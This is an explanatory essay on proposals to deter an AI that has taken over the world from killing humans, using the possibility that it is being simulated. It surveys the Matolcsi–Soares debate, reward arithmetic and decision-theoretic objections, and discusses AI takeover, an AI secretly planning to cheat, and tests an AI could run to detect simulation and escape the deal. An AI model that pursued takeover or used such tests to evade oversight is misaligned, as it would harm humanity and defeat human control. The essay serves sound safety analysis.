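# Do simulation-based deals with unaligned AI deserve effort in AI safety strategy?

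## What is a simulation-based deal, and where did the idea come from?

A simulation-based deal is a proposed arrangement in which an AI that has seized control of the world spares the people in it because the AI may be living in a simulation whose makers reward that choice. The idea has circulated since 2007, mostly on mailing lists and web forums, among people who worry that advanced AI could escape human control. So far it exists only as an argument and a handful of public promises. Working on it would take time away from other safety work, and people who find a plan based on simulated worlds absurd may stop listening to its advocates. If the plan worked, though, it would save lives after every other precaution had failed.

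David Matolcsi's essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) gives the fullest version of the idea. Suppose that humanity builds AI far more capable than itself and keeps control of it. Much later, with vast computing power and that AI's help, people run many simulations of societies like today's, each on the verge of building its first powerful AI. In some of these simulations, the AI breaks loose and takes over. If it then leaves the simulated humans alive and free, the people running the simulation reveal themselves and give it resources in their own world. If it harms the humans, it gets little or nothing. In an unsimulated world where humanity really did lose control, the AI that has just taken over sees what the simulated AIs saw and cannot tell its position from theirs. It gives up little by leaving people alone, so it may do so in case it is in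 a simulation and will be rewarded.

Four terms recur in the debate. An unaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want and would pursue them anyway. The standard example is a machine that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. It has no ill will toward people, but it could use the matter that they and their planet are made of. Takeover means that an AI or group of AIs gains lasting control of the world against human wishes. Base reality is the physical world that no one is simulating. A simulation pledge is a public statement, made now, that its author will support running and funding such simulations if humanity keeps control. The pledge is the only part of the deal that anyone can carry out today.

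### The simulation argument

The deal's central premise comes from an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Bostrom reasoned that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations at humanity's stage last long enough to be able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could run them choose to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. If the first two are false, the third follows because simulated minds would far outnumber original ones. Altair and Fabiano, in *Simulation Argument*, describe a civilization that runs 1,000 complete simulations of itself, so that simulated minds outnumber the originals by about a thousand to one. One of these minds, with no other evidence about whether it is simulated, should put its chance of being an original at 1 in 1,001.

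Bostrom notes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that a person can accept the simulation argument and still reject the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, by holding that one of the other two possibilities is true. A simulation-based deal tries to influence which possibility is true. Capable civilizations have some control over whether they run simulations, and a surviving humanity could resolve to run many that feature an AI in the middle of a takeover. These would take little computing power by the standards of an advanced civilization, because an AI that has only just won controls a small part of one planet's resources, which leaves far less to model than if it had already spread across galaxies.

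Writers on the subject also weigh copies by measure, the weight given to a possible world or branch of reality when adding up outcomes across many of them. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, for instance, reality splits into branches, and some carry much more weight than others. A thousand simulations in a branch with a millionth of the weight would count for less than a single base reality in the heavier branch. In the main sceptical text, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Nate Soares grants that some copies of him exist in simulations, and so that "there's some degree to which we're in a simulation". But he thinks, in a passage that Matolcsi quotes, that this degree is probably small compared with the degree to which we exist in raw physics. An AI that shared this view could accept every step of Bostrom's reasoning and still give the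 simulators little thought.

### Causal and logical decision theories

How an AI makes decisions partly determines whether uncertainty about being in a simulation would change its behavior. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A predictor forecasts a player's choice and fills two boxes before the player arrives. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only Box A, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

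Causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the player does now can change what is in A, and taking B adds $1,000 either way. Logical decision theories, a family that includes functional and updateless decision theory, recommend taking only A. Under these theories, the player should choose as if the choice also determines the output of every accurate prediction or copy of the player's reasoning. The predictor made its forecast by working out how the player would reason, so a player whose reasoning leads to taking only A can expect to find the million in it.

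The advice holds even if the predictor is quite poor. If it is right with probability *p*, taking A alone brings in *p* × $1,000,000 on average, while taking both brings in (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first sum is larger whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, the threshold Soares gives. But the advice does require the contents of the box to depend on the choice. Soares describes a variant in which the being with the boxes puts the million in A regardless of what the player will do, and there a logical reasoner takes both boxes, as a causal one would. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer that reasons logically cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips. Soares wrote the essay because people who have heard that such agents cooperate with one another sometimes wrongly conclude that they are good-natured.

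### Two routes to cooperation

An AI that has just taken over might spare people because it is unsure whether it is in a simulation. This can hold even if it follows causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause. If it is in a simulation, sparing people will cause the simulators to reward it. A shopkeeper who suspects that some customers are inspectors has the same reason to weigh goods honestly. The AI compares the reward, discounted by the chance that no simulators exist, with what it would give up by letting people live. It can reason this way without an unusual decision theory, as long as it has real doubt about whether it is in a simulation and a reasonable guess about what the simulators would want.

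Acausal trade, by contrast, is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. The AI may be certain that it is in base reality, but it considers that humanity kept control in some other branch or possible world, and that the people there would want their less fortunate counterparts to live. Those people might devote resources to the AI's goals in their own world, provided they predict that the AI would spare people in this one. A causal reasoner that is sure it is in base reality has no reason to accept, since nothing it does can affect the other world. An AI with a logical decision theory may see a reason to accept, the same one that leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

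The line between a simulation-based deal and acausal trade blurs when an agent doesn't ask which of its copies it is and instead chooses for all of them, simulated and real. Matolcsi considers the two basically the same proposal and prefers to talk about simulations, on the grounds that people get confused more easily when they talk about acausal trade. Calling it trade does make it clearer that a surviving civilization gives up something it could have used for itself for every rescue in a lost world.

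Distinguishing the routes still helps, because some objections apply to only one of them. In online discussion of his essay, Soares remarked that survivors would struggle to work out which AI had killed their counterparts elsewhere, and therefore what to offer it in return. This is a serious difficulty for a trader who must guess what a distant partner wants. Simulators can study the AI directly to learn what it wants, although they would still need to simulate a wide enough range of AIs for the real one to think it is one of them.

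The simulation route may also rely on exotic reasoning, though by the humans rather than the AI. The AI can decide whether to accept the deal by considering only cause and effect. But the humans who would reward a simulated AI live in a world where the takeover never happened, and nothing they give it will reach a world where it did. Once they are safe, they would have to keep the deal because they promised to, or because they follow a logical decision theory that recommends it.

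Nobody now alive can build a simulation that would fool an AI capable of taking over the world. Matolcsi concedes this and relies on what a far more advanced civilization could build. People today also can't predict such an AI well enough to take part in an acausal trade. Their actions would have to depend on what the AI was later going to do, as the contents of box A depend on the player. They don't understand the AI's workings well enough for that, and, as Soares argues, an AI that meant to keep its word and one that meant to break it could look the same to them. The AI can read whatever people have written and may model them very well. On the human side, successors who may never exist would have to do all the simulating and predicting, and a pledge made today serves only as evidence of what those successors would do.

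### From Nelson to Matolcsi

Matolcsi traces the argument to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Nelson asked readers to imagine that in 2040 people would either invent a friendly AI or accidentally release a rogue one. The rogue AI's only goal would be to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it would be about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson suggested promising, loudly and credibly in 2007, that if the friendly AI arrived, Nelson would later ask it to create a copy of the hypothetical rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it was about to destroy humanity. If the copy went ahead, Nelson would shut it down before it finished the calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly instead, it could complete the calculation by harmless means. A real rogue AI would have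 read the promise on the internet and could not be sure that it was not the copy. Nelson thought the plan had a low but nonzero chance of success.

Nelson then added a more ambitious promise. Once the friendly AI existed, Nelson would ask it which promise someone could have made in 2007 would have worked best, and would then act as though that had been the promise all along. If this is sound, people have much less to work out in advance, because the friendly AI, which would be much more capable than they are, would design the offer later.

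Nelson spoke of deterrence and described the promise as a threat, and some readers responded in those terms. One suggested that a rogue AI could modify itself before observing the outside world so that it could not understand such threats. Others recast the scheme as cooperation, with rogue and friendly AIs simulating one another for mutual benefit.

Bostrom took up the idea in a short boxed passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "anthropic capture", and drew a distinction that Nelson's example had hidden, between goals that a small amount of resources would satisfy and goals that would take far more. The AI in Nelson's example only needs a calculation to 400 places, which it can complete on a simulator's hardware. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make vastly more of them in base reality than in a simulation, so it might act as if the simulation hypothesis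 were false even while thinking it probably true. Bostrom therefore expected anthropic capture to work best on AIs with modest goals, which might cooperate even when they had the power to take over. In an endnote, Bostrom cautions that people are unlikely to work out what such esoteric considerations mean in practice before they have made progress on more mundane ones.

A later paper, *Message to Any Future AI*, builds on Nelson's proposal and addresses the argument directly to a future AI. It says the AI is probably inside a simulation, perhaps one of several nested simulations, that tests whether it is benevolent towards humans.

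By 2022 a looser hope had spread that a superintelligent AI would leave humanity something for game-theoretic reasons alone. Soares cites a tweet in which Will Eden suggested that a paperclip maximizer might leave people a few stars or galaxies, and replies that an AI won't be generous if it gains nothing by it. Two years later Matolcsi answered that Soares had refuted weak versions of the idea but not the strongest one. Matolcsi's version asks less of the AI than Nelson's did, because the AI only has to leave people alone, not become friendly. It also offers the AI a reward in the simulators' own world that is larger than what the AI gives up. This reward is meant to appeal to an insatiable paperclip maximizer, the case in which Bostrom thought the simulation hypothesis might carry little weight.

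The two essays lead to opposite advice. Soares considers hope of a bargain false reassurance. He expects that, by default, humanity will simply launch an unaligned AI that never had any reason to trade, and he thinks clever talk of logical bargains distracts people from where the hard work lies. Matolcsi sees the deal as good insurance, because a surviving civilization would give up only a tiny share of its resources and the chance that an AI kills everyone would fall substantially. Matolcsi considers the argument a strong case against putting that chance above 80 percent, and wrote the essay mainly so that a future AI might find it and take it as evidence. Matolcsi also warns against complacency, because a takeover could still kill a great many people and humanity would lose nearly everything beyond the Earth.

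These claims are partly about different downsides. Matolcsi estimates what people would give up in the distant future, after they had succeeded. Soares worries about harm to the judgment of people working on the problem now, which could be large even if people later gave up only a few planets.

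## What exactly would the AI be offered, and when would accepting pay?

Matolcsi's offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* is a rule of conduct for an AI that has just taken over, with a schedule of rewards for following it. The AI has to infer these terms from what people have written and from what it expects their descendants to want. Whether it gains by accepting depends partly on how it adds up outcomes, and even more on whether sparing people means giving up a single planet or delaying its spread through space by a year.

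### The terms

The simulators only have to fool the simulated AI for a short period, after it becomes able to win and before it builds far more intelligent successors. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough. If they weren't, the simulators could set aside real planets, surround them with false stars and wait for life to evolve and build AI there, while tiny robots monitored them.

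Running such worlds raises a moral problem, because the people in them would live through a takeover and some would suffer or die. Matolcsi would rather fill the simulations with figures that have no experiences, or with willing actors from outside. If the AI could detect this, the simulators would owe the simulated people an afterlife good enough to leave them glad they had existed. The AI itself can't be an actor, because if simulators refused on principle to create an AI with feelings, any real AI with feelings would know it was not in a simulation and have no reason to accept the offer.

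Once the AI has won, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm humans, and so that humans can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may intervene only as much as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out with new technology. The AI may use everything beyond the Earth.

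The AI has to make this change before it becomes intelligent or well informed enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Otherwise it could leave people alone for a while, establish that it was in base reality, and then kill them. A commenter named Buck pointed out under the essay that waiting would let the AI avoid leaving people their sunlight in the long run, though it would still have to keep them alive during its early growth. Matolcsi's terms rule this out by treating any test as a breach. The AI forfeits its reward if, before binding itself, it builds successors that might see through the deception or runs computations chosen to strain the simulators' hardware. Large-scale space colonization also counts as a test, since it would force the simulators to model a much bigger world.

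The AI may find it hard to bind itself. It would have to ensure that the restriction survived every later redesign of its own mind, which is much the same problem its human makers failed to solve. Matolcsi lets it take as long as it needs, and thinks the work would take little extra effort, because a prudent AI would want to solve the problem before building smarter successors anyway. After that, it is free to expand. As it occupies more of space, it will become more confident that nobody would bother to simulate so large a world, but the restriction will already be in place.

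If all this happens inside a simulation, the simulators use their own far more advanced AI to check that the restriction will hold. They then give the simulated AI ten planets in their universe, to use as it likes so long as it doesn't torture sentient beings.

### Smaller rewards and refusals

The figure of ten planets is a placeholder, and Matolcsi leaves it to the successors to decide how many simulations to run and how large a reward to give in each, once they know more about how likely humanity was to keep control. In Matolcsi's sketch, the reward shrinks in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking over, but the AI would still get two planets if it left some human population permanently alive and free. It would also get two if it killed everyone but scanned their brains first and ran the copies in a virtual world, provided the copies had experiences like those of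 the originals. The AI could earn another ten planets by improving the Earth in ways that the simulators approved of and its inhabitants didn't much mind.

These deductions give the AI little reason to take over gently. It would lose one planet for killing a tenth of humanity, and only if it was in a simulation. In base reality, even a slightly better chance of winning would be worth far more than a planet, since the winner gets everything within reach. Matolcsi accepts that the AI would use weapons of mass destruction where they helped it to win, though it would have no reason to bomb a country that posed no obstacle.

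An AI that harms people unnecessarily, or that starts testing before it has bound itself, gets no planets. The simulators stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi wants even this AI to be better off for having existed, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer doesn't amount to a threat.

Some AIs would want things that the simulators could not ethically provide. Matolcsi imagines an AI that loves hunting foxes, and suggests giving it 30 planets of robot foxes that feel nothing instead of 10 planets of real ones. He concedes that there may be no acceptable deal with some AIs.

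Extra planets mean little to an AI that cares only about its own survival or about finishing one large but limited task, so the simulators would offer it better odds of survival instead. They would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shares human goals and also protects the old AI. If it kept power but left people alone, it would have a 50 percent chance of survival, and if it harmed people, at most 25 percent. Leaving the Earth alone would therefore at least double its odds while taking almost nothing from it. Handing over the rest of the universe is a much larger request. Matolcsi later agreed with critics in the discussion that this part would probably fail, because other simulators could make rival demands of the same AI.

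### An AI that asks whether it is in a simulation

Suppose that the AI wants planets and is unsure where it is. Let *q* be its credence, or degree of belief, that it is in a simulation whose makers will pay it for sparing people. Let *R* be the reward and *c* what it gives up by sparing people in base reality. In a simulation it gives up nothing of value, because the simulated Earth was never going to be its to keep. Sparing people therefore pays when

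*qR* > (1 − *q*)*c*

which is the same as saying that *q* must exceed *c*/(*R* + *c*). With a reward of ten planets and a cost of one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Raising the reward to 100 planets lowers it to 1/101, just under 1 percent, and a reward of 1,000 planets lowers it to about 0.1 percent. The AI can think it quite unlikely that anyone will pay and still do better by accepting.

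The value of *q* depends on how many simulations the AI expects. In an exchange with Soares, Matolcsi supposes that people keep control in half of all worlds and run two simulations of a takeover in each of those worlds. There is then one real takeover for every two simulated ones, so an AI that knows nothing else should put its chance of being in a simulation at two-thirds. If people keep control in a share *p* of worlds and run *N* simulations in each, then *q* equals *pN*/(*pN* + 1 − *p*). Even if people keep control in only 1 percent of worlds, running ten simulations in each raises *q* to just above 1/11.

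This count gives every copy of the AI equal weight, an assumption that Soares rejects. It also leaves out simulations run by beings who are indifferent to humans. Matolcsi thinks an AI wondering who would simulate the Earth at this moment in its history would think first of the Earth's own descendants, and that descendants friendly to people would have at least as much reason to run such simulations as unaligned AIs would. Those friendly descendants could strengthen the case by choosing carefully what to simulate. If they simulated civilizations more disorganized than ours, a real AI that had easily beaten its makers might suspect that it was in one of those simulations, and that the humans outside were more competent. Simulating universes much smaller than ours could also lead a real AI to suspect that its simulators were so rich that a tiny share of their wealth would exceed everything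 it could see.

### An AI that counts resources across worlds

A paperclip maximizer might instead choose a single policy for all its copies, so as to get the most paperclips across all worlds, each weighted by its measure. Let *p* again be the share of worlds that people win. In those worlds they devote a fraction *y* of their universe to the AI's goals, and in the others the AI gives up a fraction *c* of its universe by sparing people. The policy yields more paperclips when

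*py* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If the total payment is fixed, the number of simulations does not change how much the AI's goals gain. Suppose people win 1 percent of worlds and run ten simulations in each, paying ten planets every time, for a total of 100 planets per surviving world. The AI's goals would gain exactly as much if they ran a single simulation and paid 100 planets. An AI that considers whether it is in a simulation would also find the two arrangements equally attractive if it went by expected value. With one simulation its *q* falls to 1 percent, but the larger reward lowers the threshold for accepting to just under 1 percent. Dividing a fixed budget among more simulations raises the chance of a reward and shrinks the reward by the same factor. Extra simulations at ten planets each strengthen the offer only because they increase the total that the survivors pay.

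Soares concludes in the discussion that the simulations add nothing to the argument. Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, calls them mostly a distraction from the trade between worlds. Matolcsi accepts the arithmetic for an AI that maximizes expected resources but would still divide the reward among many simulations. Running a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each would take only slightly more resources than running one with a reward of ten million, since most of the resources go to the planets. Using many simulations might also persuade a less consistent AI, one that spares people because it thinks it is probably in a simulation and doesn't calculate the expected reward. It is an open question whether the first AI able to take over would reason in either way.

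The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave example numbers for the trade in the same discussion. If evolved life, including humans and aliens, controls 1 percent of the total measure and is willing to use a millionth of its resources to save civilizations that have lost control of their AI, then *py* is one part in 100 million. Accepting the deal is then worthwhile for the AI as long as sparing people takes no more than about that share of its universe. Greenblatt meant the 1 percent as a conservative guess, but Soares believes the share held by people who could compensate the AI for sparing us may be far smaller.

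One part in 100 million of the reachable universe is about 200 of its roughly 20 billion galaxies, so the AI could give up that many and still break even. If sparing people meant giving up only one planet, Greenblatt's offer would be far more generous than necessary.

### The cost of delay

The quickest way for an AI to spread through space may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for launching probes, which would leave the planet uninhabitable. Sparing people would then slow the launch, and the AI could reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of space continually carries distant ones out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) works out what a spacefaring civilization could reach within these limits, and calls the region it can still influence the affectable universe. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the yearly loss at "about one part in five billion" and presents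 the figure as a reason for humanity not to hurry.

Matolcsi puts the loss at about three galaxies for each year of delay, which is a small share of the whole but far more than the ten planets offered. Three galaxies contain something like 100 billion planets, even at one planet per star. Under the formula for an AI that is unsure where it is, a reward of ten planets would justify a year's delay only if the AI was more than 99.99999999 percent sure that someone would give it the reward. The reward therefore has to grow with the expected loss. Matolcsi proposes that the simulators find out how much a given AI expects to lose by the delay and give it substantially more than that. Greenblatt likewise thinks that a sensible reward would be between a billionth and a ten-millionth of all resources.

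The AI could lose more by waiting if rival civilizations are expanding towards it, because each year they would claim space that it could have had. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest one is probably at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common, one would have taken the Earth already. Matolcsi infers from this that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million of the space it could have had for each year it waits.

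Greenblatt's offer covers the loss from cosmic expansion about 50 times over, but it exceeds Matolcsi's allowance for rivals by only 1 percent, and that allowance may be too low. Suppose two civilizations 100 million light years apart expand toward each other at close to the speed of light. If they start at the same time, they meet halfway, after 50 million light years. If one starts a year late, the meeting point moves half a light year toward it, and it loses one part in 100 million of its distance. An AI that delayed a year with such rivals on every side would lose about three times that share of its volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance. On Greenblatt's figures, the offer would then no longer cover the loss.

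The result is just as sensitive to how much survivors contribute. Matolcsi expects people to contribute some fraction of one part in 10 million quite readily, less than a tenth of what Greenblatt assumes. The table gives the smallest share of worlds, *p*, that the contributing side must control for the deal to be worth a year's delay.

| What a year's delay costs the AI | If survivors pay one part in a million | If survivors pay one part in 10 million |
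|---|---|---|
| One part in 5 billion (cosmic expansion alone) | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| One part in 100 million (Matolcsi's allowance for rivals) | 1% | 9% |
| Three parts in 100 million (rivals on every side) | 3% | 23% |

The delay might be much shorter than a year. Matolcsi points out that the AI could build its factories on Mars, and that it would be wise to make its successors reliable before sending probes beyond its control. If that work takes years anyway, leaving people alive adds no delay. The AI may also not care about the last few galaxies it could reach.

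Habryka argues in the discussion that the AI would give up far more by sparing people, because doing so could endanger its victory. During an extra year on Earth, someone might build a hostile AI or an asteroid might strike. If that year added even a one-in-10-million chance of losing everything, the AI's expected loss would be ten times what Greenblatt's figures cover. Matolcsi answers that, under the offer, the AI would only have to spare people once it is secure enough to prevent rivals, and that hunting down everyone in Argentina would hardly help it become that secure. But Greenblatt agrees that the AI would have to give up far more if the aim is to change how it takes over, or if several AIs are racing one another.

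The AI could also comply by killing everyone quickly, scanning their brains and reviving them later. Greenblatt notes that this would presumably avoid most of the losses from keeping people alive. Under Matolcsi's schedule, the AI would then receive two planets instead of ten, so an AI that gave even odds of being in a simulation would choose this option whenever keeping people physically alive would lose it over eight planets more than scanning them would. A delay of even a few minutes would lose it more than that. To prevent this, the simulators would have to raise the payment for living people enough to cover the delay, without raising the payment for copies.

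### Simulations run by the AI

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, objected that an AI that has already won could also run simulations of young AIs in the same position, to make its past self doubt that humans were the simulators. The AI would have most of the worlds, and so most of the resources, and its simulations could be short and crude as long as they fooled a young AI. If people win a share *p* of worlds and run *s* simulations in each, the AI needs only about *sp*/*p*′ simulations in each of its own worlds to lower its past self's credence in a human-run simulation to *p*′. If *p* is 1 percent and people run a million simulations in each of their worlds, ten million in each of the AI's worlds would lower that credence to 0.1 percent.

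Matolcsi replied in the discussion that running simulations would take relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to reward the AIs inside them and offer more than humanity does. The arithmetic supports this. A simulation that gives no reward whatever the young AI does gives it no reason to choose either way. Adding many of these lowers its credence in base reality and its credence in a human-run simulation by the same factor, so the comparison between the reward and what it would give up doesn't change. They would sway only an AI that acted on where it most probably was and ignored the stakes in each place.

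Simulations that rewarded young AIs for seizing the Earth would compete with the human offer, but only for some kinds of AI. A paperclip maximizer that counts paperclips across all worlds gains nothing when its own successor rewards it with planets, because the successor would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, whereas planets from humans would add to the total. The counteroffer would more easily win over an AI that cares about its own survival, and Matolcsi admits to not knowing how such an AI would respond if it expected a future self to conquer the universe and grant eternal life to simulated copies of its younger self. Even then, the AI would give up so little by sparing people that a modest chance of human simulators could be reason enough to do so.

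Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would happen, because an agent with a good decision theory would ignore the number of simulations on both sides. He expected ordinary bargaining instead. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight over a pie, Bob can expect to negotiate a slice roughly in proportion to his small chance of winning. Humanity's share might give it another billion years or only one, and Bushnaq saw no way to tell which. Greenblatt answered that even one part in 100 million of expected resources would probably be enough to keep people from being killed.

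Other parties might also want to influence the AI. A commenter, artifex0, asked why a paperclip maximizer elsewhere wouldn't run simulations that rewarded young AIs for making paperclips. Matolcsi expects few such AIs to compete for the Earth. Many people would give a galaxy to save it, because their friends and families live there. An AI with no attachment to the planet would value it only for its matter and the time saved by using it.

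## Do the objections from decision theory defeat the offer?

Soares wrote *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* two years before Matolcsi published his offer. It is a dialogue with an imagined opponent who keeps proposing new bargains with the AI. Most of these bargains ask the AI for half the universe, and some rely on punishing it. Matolcsi asks for one planet, would give the AI resources in return from worlds that people had won, and would not punish an AI for refusing. Six of Soares's objections matter here, and several are sound but apply only to the larger or harsher bargains.

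### Cooperating only for gain

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Two agents with logical decision theories can cooperate if they understand each other, since each expects the other's reasoning to mirror its own. Soares points out that such an agent would betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate regardless and the agent gains nothing by cooperating. People who release an AI they don't understand are like the rock. They have already made their move, and an AI that wants paperclips can make more of them by using those people as material.

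Soares allows one exception, which is that an agent would cooperate with rocks if it expected to deal mostly with others who would punish it for betraying the rocks. "Mostly" is measured by wealth, meaning how many paperclips those others could offer the agent. Soares doubts that anyone who would punish such a betrayal has enough to make up for the loss of half a universe.

Matolcsi can accept all of this, because the AI in his proposal spares people in order to get more planets. But the rock example does show that the offer works only if AIs that kill people don't get the ten planets. If a surviving civilization rewarded every AI it simulated, whatever the AI had done, an AI that expected this would take the Earth and collect the reward as well.

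### Reading the AI's mind

A trade also requires the human side to respond to what the AI would really do. Soares imagines a person who has a paperclip maximizer locked in a box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. The person studies its code, understands part of it and estimates a 50 percent chance that it will keep its word. That makes the deal worth a quarter of the universe in expectation, which is more than the person expects to get from whatever AI comes next, so the person opens the box. But the person would have released any AI that looked equally promising, including one that planned to cheat. An AI can therefore cheat and still be released, and it makes twice as many paperclips as it would by keeping its word.

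The AI could hide a kind of password in a part of its mind that people can't interpret, then cooperate with any partner capable enough to find it and cheat people who missed it. Noosphere89 (2022) objected in *Logical Decision Theories* that research on extracting what an AI knows might give people the insight they lack. Soares suspects that anyone who understood an AI's mind that well could build a safe AI instead and wouldn't need to trade.

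*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a friendlier case with the same requirement. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take them to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. A causal reasoner would have no reason to pay once in town, so a driver who predicts this will leave them behind. An agent that follows functional decision theory would pay, so it gets the lift without signing a contract. This works better the more accurately the driver predicts, and if the driver picked up every traveller, nobody would have a reason to pay.

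Matolcsi's offer doesn't require anyone to judge an AI before releasing it, because the AI has already escaped, both in the simulation and in base reality. The simulators reward the AI only after they have watched what it does and a far more capable AI has inspected its code, so the reward depends directly on its conduct.

Soares's objection is stronger against a pure trade between worlds, in which survivors have to predict the choices of an AI they have never met. Greenblatt pointed out in the discussion of Matolcsi's essay that the AI may also fail to predict the survivors. It would have to give up the most during and just after the takeover, perhaps before it can predict distant civilizations well. If its early choices don't depend on what those civilizations do, and both sides know this, no trade takes place. Greenblatt thinks a binding, well-specified commitment by humanity might get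 around the problem.

Soares also doubts that people could explain what they wanted. An AI that had promised to fill half the universe with good things might deliver "vaguely human-shaped piles of paperclips", because it may lack people's concept of "good". Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what the simulators will reward, much as it learned in training to predict which actions would earn human approval. This prediction is harder because the AI has never dealt with the simulators. But leaving people alone is far easier to describe than an ideal world, and Matolcsi would accept an imperfect result.

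### Paying the AI out of its own gift

One plan in Soares's dialogue is to ask the AI for half the universe, use that half to run many simulations of it, and reward the copies with 1 percent of the universe if they give up half. By Soares's scoring, an AI that refuses turns the whole universe into paperclips and gets 1, while an AI that agrees keeps half and gets back 1 percent, for a score of 0.51. Any plan of this type fails because the payment has to come out of the gift. An AI that gives away a share *g* and gets back *r* ends up with 1 − *g* + *r*, and *r* can't exceed *g*. Adding more copies doesn't help, because an AI that refuses knows that nobody will ever run them.

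Matolcsi agrees that such a plan couldn't work. In his proposal, the rewards come from worlds where people kept control and never needed the AI's generosity, so the rewards can exceed what the AI gives up.

Soares at first misread how much Matolcsi's essay was asking for. In a comment under it, he supposed that humanity survived in one in a billion branches of reality and simulated the AI a trillion times there, so that simulated copies outnumbered real ones by a thousand to one. He argued that the AI would still do better by seizing the universe, since the survivors couldn't match that even by handing over everything they had. This is correct if humanity is asking for the universe. A billionth of the reachable universe is only about 20 of its 20 billion galaxies, but 20 galaxies would be a lot to give for one planet. After Greenblatt pointed out what Matolcsi was asking for, Soares added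 a note that his criticism was invalid if people wanted only a planet. In a second attempt, he blamed the mistake on his reading comprehension and asked instead whether the survivors would have enough to offer.

### Telling a simulation from reality

Another idea is to train a young AI in increasingly realistic games, so that it never knows when it has reached the real world. Soares expects it to know, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could build now and is the first setting in which the AI can find a convincing explanation of its own origins. Reality also responds realistically to a superintelligent actor. To fake a stock market's reaction to brilliant trades, a simulator might have to simulate the brains of all the traders. The AI could also set itself a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a huge number.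 If a correct answer comes back, something must have done the computation. A commenter under the essay imagined an AI building a planet-sized computer for such tests, which would force the simulators to use more computing power than the AI itself.

Matolcsi accepts the point about present technology. But his simulators are descendants with the resources of whole galaxies, and under his terms an AI that runs such tests before binding itself forfeits the reward. The AI also can't be sure what a test would prove, because it doesn't know how much computing power simulators would have or whether their world would have the same physics. Simulators could also interfere with its sensors or its thoughts. Matolcsi has moral qualms about tampering with its thoughts, and Soares remarked that intercepting an AI's checks on its own reasoning comes close to threatening it.

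In the discussion, Soares also argued that an AI could get evidence about whether it is simulated without running an experiment. The simulators don't know exactly which AIs have arisen in base reality, so they have to guess, and most of the AIs they might guess never arose anywhere. An AI could therefore conclude that it is much more likely to be real than to be one of their guesses. Matolcsi replied that the AI knows no more than the simulators do. It can see how strong gravity is and that its makers have two eyes, but it doesn't know how common such facts are in base reality, so each detail is as surprising if the AI is real as if it is simulated. Soares later conceded the main point, though he still expects a superintelligence to be hard to fool in practice.

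If the reward is large enough, the offer can work even if the AI thinks there is only a small chance that it is in a simulation. Detection therefore defeats the offer only if it makes the AI nearly certain that it is not in one. Soares's tests might do that for an AI with time to run them. Nobody today can test whether a young AI could become that sure just by observing its surroundings.

### Offers and threats

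Some AIs might care only about their own sensory experience and want only to keep their reward signal at 1 for as long as possible. Soares's imagined opponent proposes that, in the few worlds where people survive, the survivors run huge numbers of copies of such an AI and give a reward of 0 to every copy that betrays them. Soares calls this a threat, because the survivors would be using their own resources to make the AI worse off in the hope of changing its behavior.

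*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) explains why an agent might ignore threats, using the example of Fiona, an agent who is blackmailed by someone who can predict her response. Under the theory, she should evaluate refusing by imagining a world in which agents who reason as she does refuse. Nobody would have blackmailed her in that world, so she refuses even after receiving the demand. In Soares's scoring, an AI that gives in to threats attracts them and ends up with many copies whose reward averages 0.5, while an AI that never gives in will very likely exist only once and get a reward of 1.

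Soares adds that a threat can influence such an agent only if people would carry it out while knowing for certain that it had no effect. Anyone who defends the threat because it might work does not meet this condition. He also expects that an AI that gave in to people would lose far more to others, who would deliberately make themselves irrational if that let them extort it.

He offers all this as a strong guess about how advanced agents behave, but real systems may behave differently. In experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), researchers instructed language-model agents to ignore silly or empty threats but always give in to highly effective ones. An agent that followed those instructions would behave nothing like Fiona.

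Matolcsi's main offer is not a threat, unlike Nelson's original promise. An AI that refuses the offer still gets a server to run on, and withholding the ten planets takes away nothing a paperclip maximizer would otherwise have had. The simulators also keep those planets for themselves, whereas carrying out a threat would use up their resources. Matolcsi rejects punishment on moral grounds and accepts that it might not work anyway.

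The distinction isn't always clear. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) notes that blackmail is hard to define, so an AI could not easily rewrite its goals to never give in to blackmail but still, for example, bribe some of its enemies to become allies.

Suppose an AI cares about the average experience of all its copies. If left alone in base reality, it could keep its reward at 1. Simulators who add a million copies will lower the average unless every copy does just as well, including those that refuse the deal. But if the copies that refuse do just as well, the AI has no reason to accept.

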